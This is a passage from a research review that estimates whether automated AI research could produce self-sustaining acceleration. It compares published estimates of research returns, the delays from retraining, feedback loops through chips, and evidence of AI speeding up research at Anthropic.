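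Amdahl's law also makes the exact value of λ less important. With a thousand times as many researchers, the part of the cycle that can be sped up would run about 8 times as fast if λ is 0.3, and about 32 times as fast if it is 0.5. With a fifth of the cycle fixed, the whole cycle would run 3.3 times as fast in the first case and 4.4 times as fast in the second.

Training is the best-known slow step. Davidson estimated in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) that training a leading AI system took about three months. At that time, one to two years usually passed between a company's leading models, so training took perhaps an eighth to a quarter of the cycle. Pretraining accounted for most of the training time. Eth and Davidson noted that the later training stages were getting longer and contributing more to what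 models could do.

Large experiments are slow for the same reason as training runs, and they take even longer when chips are scarce. According to Ord, an AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He expects gains from the fastest kinds of improvement to run out quickly unless the slower ones also advance. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold might improve for a while, but he thinks it is very unlikely to go far without a better model.

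Human review also takes time, and it could become the longest step if everything else speeds up. Davidson and Houlden leave it out of their simulation, which assumes that nobody pauses to understand new developments, check that they are safe or assess the legal risks. A company that required 30 days of review before each new system helped with research could complete at most twelve rounds a year. But people can skip a review, unlike a training run, so this limit depends on how well the review rule is enforced.

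Amdahl's law limits how many cycles a company completes in a year, but not how much the company gains from each one. A larger staff could use the 20 days of training to prepare many more improvements for the next run. The training time may not stay fixed either, because a company would have a strong reason to shorten it if it took up 20 of the 20.1 days in a cycle.

### How retraining could get faster

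Eth and Davidson argue that companies choose the length of their training runs. A longer run gets more use out of the same chips, but the new model arrives later. When progress is fast, a model that takes months to train may be out of date by the time it is ready, so companies would prefer shorter runs.

Better algorithms would let an AI company shorten its training runs and improve its models at the same time. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training takes two months and then becomes 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Eth and Davidson think that if each run can be shorter than the last, retraining would probably delay self-sustaining acceleration but not prevent it.

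Davidson estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, each training run also has to take half as long. This requires one more doubling of efficiency, which the company uses to shorten the run instead of improving the model. Progress therefore needs six doublings instead of five to reach twice the pace, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so it matters most in the most extreme scenarios.

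He got a much longer delay from a second model, in which AI suddenly takes over all AI research while training runs are still long. Software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025, and the company uses half its computing power to improve algorithms and half to keep retraining. The table gives the number of months until capability reaches infinity in the model, which is useful only for comparing the cases:

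| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the process about three times as long. Davidson explains that the 20% figure assumes AI takes over research gradually, so companies have already shortened their training runs by the time progress is very fast. The gradual case seems closer to what is happening, since AI systems already do a growing share of AI research.

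Both calculations assume that a run with half the computation takes half the time. This requires the company to keep spreading the work over many chips at once, and Davidson warns that if it can't, retraining could slow progress much more. Some improvements need no retraining, such as better instructions, better tools, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less computation to run. Under a cap, these methods could still increase the number of human-level researchers. Exceeding the cap would more often require a new training run, which takes time and which inspectors could look for.

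### If each round takes a minimum time

Training can get shorter, but probably not arbitrarily short. Ord argues that the generation time, the length of one full round of improvement, largely determines whether progress could ever head towards infinity.

He compares AI research to a microphone that picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to notice, but a round of AI research may last months.

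Let Aₙ be the level of AI after n rounds and Tₙ the time that round n takes. Ord proves that A reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could complete infinitely many steps.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

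If only finitely many rounds can happen before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, the total on that date is finite. If infinitely many rounds can happen but their gains add up to a finite total, A never passes that total. If infinitely many rounds can happen before a given date and the sum of their gains grows without limit, A passes every finite level before that date.

The Zeno condition holds only if rounds shorten fast enough for their total time to be finite. If the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take 24 months, so the condition holds. If round n instead takes 12/n months, the rounds take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on. They still become arbitrarily short, but a thousand rounds take about seven and a half years and a million take about fourteen. The total has no upper limit, so only finitely many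 rounds happen before any given date.

Larger gains can't make up for this. Ord describes a case in which round n takes a time proportional to 1/n, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity. If the times shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, A does reach infinity, even if round n adds only 1/n to it.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or AI systems could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If generation times have any minimum, even one second, the Zeno condition fails. But growth can still be faster than exponential, because each round may bring a larger proportional gain than the last. Suppose every round takes a month and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five months. A doubles once in the first month and almost eleven times in the fifth.

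He considers it plausible that each round would instead multiply A by about the same factor. Progress would then accelerate while AI systems shortened the generation time from human speed to machine speed. Once they could not shorten it any further, A would grow at a steady exponential rate and eventually level off as it approached some limit.

That steady rate could still be very high. If each round made algorithms 1.5 times as efficient, a minimum generation time of three months would allow a fivefold gain in a year, and a minimum of one month would allow a 130-fold gain. A rule requiring a waiting period before a new model could help build the next would impose such a minimum directly. Companies could partly offset the delay by putting more research into each round, so the rule would work better with a limit on the computing power available for research.

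Anyone enforcing such a rule would need to know the generation time. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report it, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. The doubling time of capability is not a substitute, since in the example where each round adds A², it falls from a month to less than three days while every round still takes a month.

Ord argues that measuring progress over a few years can't settle whether it will run away, because both conditions depend on what happens in all later rounds. He would treat r above 1 as some evidence of a coming explosion, and r below 1 as some evidence against it. But he points out that progress can be dangerously fast without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring ten years of progress at the human pace.

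## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software, and most of their central values lie between 0.8 and 2. That range includes 1, above which fully automated AI research on a fixed stock of chips would keep speeding up. In the formula, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it, which is 2.4 times as much if r is 0.8, twice as much if r is 1, and 1.4 times as much if r is 2.

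All the estimates compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They differ mainly in what they count as research effort and how much of the improvement they attribute to bigger computers.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

Tadepalli applies the simplest method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, to the leading AI companies. He gives growth rates in log points, meaning the natural logarithm of the factor by which something grows in a year. Efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold, and laboratory staff by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. So

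r = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Calculating from doubling times leads to the same result. Staff doubled about every 9.7 months and efficiency about every 9.0 months. On these figures, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain that automated research would need to maintain its pace.

The staff figure combines two similar numbers. OpenAI's staff has grown by about 0.85 log points a year since it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and headcount across AI laboratories by about 0.88. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four measurements that disagree much more. Dividing each of them by 0.86 shows how much depends on the choice:

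| Measure of efficiency | Log points a year | r from this measure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running openly available models at a fixed test score | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The last row comes from the retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more on larger computers contributed a factor of 2,700, and the other changes contributed a factor of only about 2.6. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first row, because the number of AI researchers depends on what it costs to run them. After simulating the uncertainty in both growth rates, he puts r between 0.45 and 2.52 with 95% confidence, and 56% of his simulations give a value above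 1. This r covers efficiency only; his model has a separate condition for capability.

The ratio is reliable only once both rates are steady, and staff numbers began growing quickly only after ChatGPT's release. When efficiency growth is close to its new steady rate g, the gap between them shrinks at a rate of β × g. If g is 0.92 per year, half the gap closes in nine months when β is 1, but in three years when β is 0.25. The true r could therefore be higher than 1.07 if β is small.

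The two growth rates come from different years. The staff figures begin in late 2022, the running costs cover April 2024 to November 2025, and the other measurements cover roughly a decade from 2012. If laboratories grew more slowly before ChatGPT, dividing old efficiency gains by recent staff growth also makes the estimate of r too low.

### Chess, where the data are best

The simple ratio can also be wrong in the other direction. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared system and publish the results. Doubling the computing time adds about 99 rating points, so they counted a new version that gains 99 points on the same hardware as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day.

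Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so simple division gives an r of about 2.4. Fitting the whole equation to about 250 data points, while allowing for random jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions, gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, about a third of the simple ratio. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Under the fitted model, much of Stockfish's progress came from easy gains or luck that would not last, whereas simple division counts all of it as sustainable.

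With a standard error of 0.15, the data cannot rule out an r of 1. The evidence that more testing led to faster progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but people may also run more tests when progress looks promising, and the researchers found no good way to correct for that. They estimated an r of about 0.25 for the US economy with a similar method, so even the lower figure for chess is high compared with research in general.

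Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives chess more weight than other software because the chess data are better, and treats the result as weak evidence against runaway progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, treats image recognition as more relevant to leading AI systems. Another advantage of the chess data is that they describe the computation needed to run the software, as Tadepalli's preferred measure does. But they measure research input by counting tests, which reflects computation at least as much as human work.

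### Fields with a single growth rate

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over many years, which is too little data to fit the equation. They instead used Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and narrowing it using that average rate. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field.

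In image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 9 months and the number of authors doubled about every 13 months, a ratio (r) of 1.45. The Bayesian method gives almost the same central value, 1.44, with a 90% range from 0.82 to 2.42. For reinforcement learning, where efficiency means how little practice a system needs, r is 1.58. For linear programming, a method of finding the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, within fixed limits, r is 1.08.

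The highest value, 3.54, is for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Its data are also among the weakest, because Erdil and colleagues had no direct measurement of how quickly the average solver had improved. They inferred it from the two-year doubling time of Moore's law and a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

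Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) extended the method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection. Measuring research effort by the number of papers, they got an r of 1.89 for language models, with a 90% range from 1.07 to 3.21. For image recognition they got 1.26, with a range from 0.73 to 2.09.

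They also tried a second approach, which counts both staff and computing power at OpenAI. If s is the share of research effort that comes from computing power, then

r = growth of efficiency / (s × growth of computing power + (1 − s) × growth of staff)

OpenAI's spending on computing power grew by about 1.3 log points a year and its staff by 0.85. To estimate s, computing's share of research spending, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's 2024 budget of about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which gives 59%. Counting only research staff, including their shares in the company, and using a broader definition of research spending gave about 75%. They settled on 67%. Weighting the two growth rates by this share, research effort grew by about 1.15 log points a year. Efficiency grew by 1.1, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Their estimate from counting papers was twice as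 high, and therefore above 1, mostly because they measured research effort differently.

### Forethought's adjustments

Eth and Davidson began with the estimate for image recognition, which they rounded to 1.4, and compared it with other fields. For algorithms in general, they divided a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gave an r of about 4, though they warned against relying on it much.

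They thought these figures left out a lot of progress. Improvements after pretraining multiply the gains from better pretraining, which might as much as double r, and gains in capability might double it again. Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the amount of hardware stops growing, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year.

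In a later paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden made similar adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, from image recognition | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Gains from later training, tools and instructions | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
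| Larger computers no longer open up new easy gains | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Research gets harder as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

For the first adjustment, they asked how many extra copies of an AI system would be as useful as training a better one. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so they chose 2. The 9/16 is the ratio of the two published doubling times for image recognition, in months. For the last adjustment, they assumed that software could become ten billion times as efficient before reaching its limits, and that r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold gain. They expected three such gains by 2030.

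The final value of r is close to the first only because the upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The upward ones almost triple r, and the downward ones then cut the result by 70%. Davidson and Houlden set their range, from 0.4 to 3.6, by dividing and multiplying their estimate by three, and they describe much of the work as guesswork.

Under a cap on capability, the first adjustment would not apply, because companies could not use more efficient training to deploy more capable models. Removing only this adjustment reduces r from 1.2 to about 0.6. Part of the second adjustment would also not apply, because later training often makes a model more capable. Removing all of the second adjustment as well would reduce r to about 0.4. By this method, a cap that companies obeyed would probably prevent self-sustaining acceleration while it lasted, even if acceleration would have occurred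 without the cap.

### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Field | Data on research effort | Method | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests per day | Equation fitted to a detailed record | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | Authors of papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
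| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Authors of papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors of papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | Papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
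| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Staff and computing power at OpenAI | Ratio of growth rates | 0.96 | None given |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | Laboratory staff | Ratio of growth rates | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson, Forethought | AI software, hardware still growing | Mostly authors of papers | Several fields, adjusted by judgement | None given | 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson, Forethought | AI software, hardware fixed | Mostly authors of papers | The same, lowered by judgement | None given | 0.5–2 |
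| Davidson and Houlden, Forethought | AI software, hardware fixed | Authors of papers | Image recognition, adjusted step by step | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, the Bayesian ones are 90% intervals, and Forethought's are judgements. All of them depend on the equation being right and the data measuring what they should, so the true uncertainty is greater.

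These rows rely partly on the same evidence. Both Forethought papers start from Erdil and colleagues' value for image recognition, which is based on a nine-month doubling time that is also one of Tadepalli's four measurements. If that doubling time were 16 months and the number of authors still doubled every 13 months, r for image recognition would be about 0.8 instead of 1.4.

### Ideas from outside

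A count of papers in one field misses ideas that came from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer of a network, and the inspiration for these came largely from image recognition. A count of a company's staff likewise misses outside work, such as the university research that OpenAI often builds on.

These omissions probably make r too low. Universities have probably added researchers and computing power more slowly than AI companies have. Including universities would therefore lower the growth rate of research effort, so the same improvement in software would imply a higher r.

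Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Dividing 0.92 by 0.21 instead of 0.86 would raise r from about 1.1 to about 4.4. This count is probably too broad, though, because it gives someone working on an unrelated application the same weight as someone improving a leading model. Ho and Whitfill also note that outside ideas may be less useful to the leading companies if nobody has shown that they work on large computers.

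Company headcounts also include people who do no research. If sales and support staff have grown faster than research staff, research effort has grown more slowly than headcount, and the estimate of r is again too low.

Leaving out work by AI systems has the opposite effect. Tadepalli treats staff growth as the growth of all research effort, reasoning that AI did only a small share of the work in the years he studied. That assumption becomes less accurate as AI does more. If AI had raised the growth of effort from 0.86 to 1.1 log points a year, r would be 0.84 instead of 1.07. Anyone who repeats the calculation with 2026 data will have to estimate how much research AI systems did, or they will credit human researchers with progress that took far more effort than the headcount shows.

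### Training costs and running costs

Most of the estimates use training compute as a proxy for running compute, but there is reason to expect running compute to fall more slowly. If developers train each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, training compute rises with the square of the model's size. An algorithm that halves the training compute for a given performance then reduces the model's size, and the compute needed to run it, by only about 29%. Training efficiency would have to double twice to double the number of AI researchers that the same hardware could run, so the true r under a limit on AI capability would be half the published figure.

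The few direct comparisons don't show such a gap. According to Eth and Davidson, OpenAI found that the computation needed to run an image recognition system halved every 15 months and the computation needed to train one halved every 16. For language models, Tadepalli's estimate of the yearly gain is slightly higher for running costs than for training. But the estimate for running costs comes from the prices of a small number of openly available models over about a year and a half, and its 90% interval, from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year, would by itself allow any r from 0.5 to 2.2.

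Estimates of r based on prices can also be too high. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, but part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and changes in companies' markups. Developers can also make a model about ten times cheaper to run, without any new ideas, by using 10 to 100 times as much computation to train it. Tadepalli's figure removes the effect of better hardware but may still include some of the effect of this extra training.

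Without a cap, training efficiency could instead make estimates of r too low, because companies could use the savings to train more capable researchers. Davidson and Houlden try to correct for this with their factor of two.

### More computers or better ideas

OpenAI's spending on computing power grew even faster than its staff. Estimates of r that count only people attribute to staff the progress that came from having more chips, so they are probably too high for a world in which computing power stops growing.

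Ho and Whitfill make the largest correction for computing power. If computing power supplies two thirds of research effort and stays fixed, extra AI researchers increase only the other third, and every value of r falls to a third. Their estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and the one based on OpenAI's staff and computing power drops from 0.96 to 0.32. Eth and Davidson only halve their range. Davidson and Houlden's two corrections together multiply r by about 0.42.

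The size of the correction depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them each year. If researchers could train a system as large as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Tadepalli leaves computing power for experiments out of his model, but says it could be one of the biggest obstacles to self-sustaining acceleration.

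A cap on what AI systems can do would not by itself stop companies from buying chips. If computing power kept growing, the uncorrected values would be closer to the truth, and efficiency would keep improving quickly even if r were well below 1. The corrected values apply only if a cap also limits computing power.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more statistical analysis of existing records will help much, and propose experiments instead. The experiments would test how much progress comes from better training data, whether researchers with more computing power make more discoveries, and how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones.

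Patel and Han have since done something close to the experiment on data. Measured in doublings, better data accounted for about two thirds of the 44-fold gain they found over six years. Dividing the combined gain by the same staff growth of 0.86 log points a year gives an r of about 0.7, or about 0.25 if only the better models are counted. Both estimates are probably too low, since staff grew more slowly in the earlier years and small models don't show gains that appear only at scale.

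Ho and Whitfill thought that a large role for data might make self-sustaining acceleration less likely. But AI systems can filter text, check answers and write new practice problems, so they may be able to improve data as well. Patel and Han's experiment shows where past gains came from, but it doesn't measure how much of the work behind them AI can take over.

The evidence on whether small experiments can identify the best algorithms is also mixed. Results from Gundlach and colleagues and from Josephson suggest that small experiments could miss the most valuable ones. A commenter on Josephson's essay replied that researchers first found the three largest advances it discusses, including the transformer, in experiments that would take about an hour on one H100 chip. That is about ten million times less computation than the leading training runs of 2025. An algorithm that helps most at large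 scale can still show enough promise in a small test for someone to pursue it. The commenter says the question is whether researchers can predict the large-scale result from the small one. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives researchers larger or smaller computing budgets at random. Historical records cannot rule out the possibility that the most promising projects attracted the most resources, but random budgets would. METR's study of the contest to train a GPT-2-level model measured how gains rise with spending, but it used one small model and a single run by agents.

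AI agents should make a proper experiment much cheaper. A company could give the same training program to groups of 1, 10 and 100 identical agents, give each group the same total computing power, and compare how much each improves the program in a week. That would measure λ. Repeating the test with a version of the program that people had already improved would measure β, the rate at which gains become harder to find. The results would come from research on small models by one kind of AI, so they might not apply to the largest training runs.

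Testing an idea at the scale of the leading models takes as much computing power as training one, so only a few companies can do it. Those companies also have the best records of their staff, experiments and gains in efficiency. Eth and Davidson propose that the companies measure software progress continuously and share the results with trusted outsiders, who could estimate r from that data instead of from counts of papers.

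## Whether AI's contribution to AI research outruns the diminishing returns

Estimates of r apply to the case where AI systems do all AI research. Until then, people do part of the work, and cheap AI labour helps less when that part holds up a project. Whether progress keeps accelerating in the meantime also depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that full automation would not guarantee an explosion, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines improve. Full automation may not be necessary either. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit if their share shrinks fast enough.

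### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli treats AI research as a large number of tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces on them per unit of computation. If a system that can already write code starts writing better code with the same amount of computation, it has become more efficient rather than more capable.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold everything else up. Even with unlimited AI labour, a staff of L people can do no more research than

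L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how far extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. If σ is 0, nothing makes up for a missing task, and the staff gain only by concentrating on the tasks left to them. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's model of automation. The table gives the most research a staff could do with unlimited AI labour, as a multiple of what the same people could do alone:

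| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 6× |
| 90% | 10× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 134,000× |

If only capability improves, the company runs short of AI labour instead. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 5,000. As AI learns more tasks, the company spreads the same chips over more of them, but its total research can't exceed the work of 6,000 people unless each chip does more.

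Suppose that a 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Acceleration then sustains itself only if both of these hold:

- efficiency: λη/β > 1
- capability: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first number, for efficiency, is r applied to the cost of running AI researchers, and it must exceed 1. The second, for capability, is how many times the ceiling set by human labour doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The lower number eventually determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, so a company with 3 for capability and 0.9 for efficiency would see its progress slow down.

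### Putting numbers on them

Tadepalli's figure for efficiency is 1.07. Capability is harder to measure, since no public list shows the tasks in AI research and which of them AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has taken over each, but it published only the totals.

He therefore uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. Since 2023 this has doubled every 131 days, or grown by 1.93 log points a year. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing if the supply of chips did. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. A parameter of 1.31 expresses this in the formula, and research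 staff grow by 0.86 log points a year:

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

With unrounded inputs he gets 3.45. At that value, each doubling of cumulative research would raise the ceiling about elevenfold, while acceleration requires only a twofold rise.

The step from METR's test to real research is the weakest part of this calculation. METR picked tasks it could time and score, and their lengths may have little to do with how people at an AI company spend their days. If long projects make up much more of the real work, the 1.31 could be as low as 0.52, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, and the result would fall to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 has nearly the same effect. The condition still holds after either change alone, but not after both, which would reduce the result to about 0.5.

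He ran 200,000 simulations, with inputs drawn from the published ranges, to see how much such doubts matter. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a runaway, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence, and the data are noisy and come from earlier years of AI development. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two numbers in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains accelerated, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

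So he advises governments that want to slow AI to restrain efficiency before capability. At his central estimate of 1.07, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the model. If the true value were 2, governments would have to halve the returns.

A cap at human level would have little effect on either condition. Capability here means the share of human tasks that AI can also do, and AI systems could learn all of them without exceeding the cap. The cap would stop them from doing a task better than the best people, but Tadepalli counts that kind of improvement as efficiency. It would also prevent an acceleration that he says his model leaves out, driven by AI systems with better judgement than any human researcher about what to work on.

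### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each step is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three, and acceleration sustains itself if that product exceeds 1.

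They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Based on past data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must then at least double research effort, which they calculate as about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so the question is whether switching to it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

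Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point raises engineers' productivity by 9% or less. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came over the 16 points, it compounds to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold.

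Records of finished work avoid some of the problems with surveys. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if a line of code is still worth as much. Others at METR disagree.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from little use to a great deal, so the latest points were probably worth more than the earliest ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising and don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold.

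The threshold is no more certain than the estimate, because it assumes that the return to research, r, is 1. The threshold would halve to about 8%, slightly below the estimate, if r were 2, and double to about 31% if r were 0.5. Published values of r cover most of the range from 0.5 to 2.

Company budgets offer another way to estimate the effect of one more point. If companies spend their money sensibly, that effect equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems, multiplied by how much a point is worth compared with running more copies. Data from 2023 put this multiplier between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI for the effect to reach 15%. No company publishes that share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six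 months, so it must have started small.

The loop could also strengthen for some abilities and not others. It needs only AI that is good at improving algorithms, and such AI might remain poor at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A cap based on tests of general ability might miss it.

### Loops through chips and money

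Better AI also earns money to spend on more chips, and it can help design the chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when several such feedback loops together produce acceleration, even if none could alone.

They put the strengths of all the links into a table, or matrix, and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, a single number for how strongly the whole system feeds itself. Growth keeps accelerating if that number exceeds 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 1% rise in the quality of software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.7% and in chips by 0.4%, and that better chips have the same effects the other way round:

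| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software | +0.7% | +0.4% |
| Yearly gain in chips | +0.4% | +0.7% |

Either field would slow down on its own, because 0.7 is below 1. When both improve by 1%, each field's yearly gain rises by a larger 1.1%, so both accelerate. The table's dominant eigenvalue is 1.1.

Feedback loops that run through factories and power stations take years to complete, whereas a software improvement can spread through a company in days. But the slower loops could matter a great deal under a long cap that didn't restrict chips.

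### The first jump in speed

When AI systems take over all of AI research, progress speeds up at once, whatever r is, because far more research is being done. In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimated this initial speed-up at between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. They combined it with their ranges for r, for duplicated work and for the distance to the limits of software, and simulated the resulting progress with a fixed stock of chips. More than three years of progress at the recent pace took less than one year in about 60% of the simulations, and more than ten years of progress took less than one year in about 20%.

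Over the first year, the initial speed-up matters more than whether r is above 1. The table uses the formula with λ at 0.3, their central value, and assumes that efficiency doubled every eight months before full automation. It gives the progress made in the first year afterwards, in years at the old pace:

| Initial speed-up | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 years | 2 years | 2.1 years |
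| 8 times | 6.3 years | 8 years | 10.8 years |
| 32 times | 16 years | 32 years | Infinite after six months |

With an initial speed-up of 8 and an r of 0.8, progress slows throughout the year but still adds up to more than six years' worth. With an initial speed-up of 2, even an r of 1.25 has little noticeable effect. Real limits would rule out the infinite case, but not necessarily early enough to help anyone enforcing a cap.

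The initial speed-up is a guess about a situation nobody has seen, which is why the range is as wide as 2 to 32. The speed-up will also arrive gradually, because AI systems are taking over research a little at a time. By the time they can do all of it, companies will already have had much of the gain.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on how much of that gain has arrived is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure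 were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

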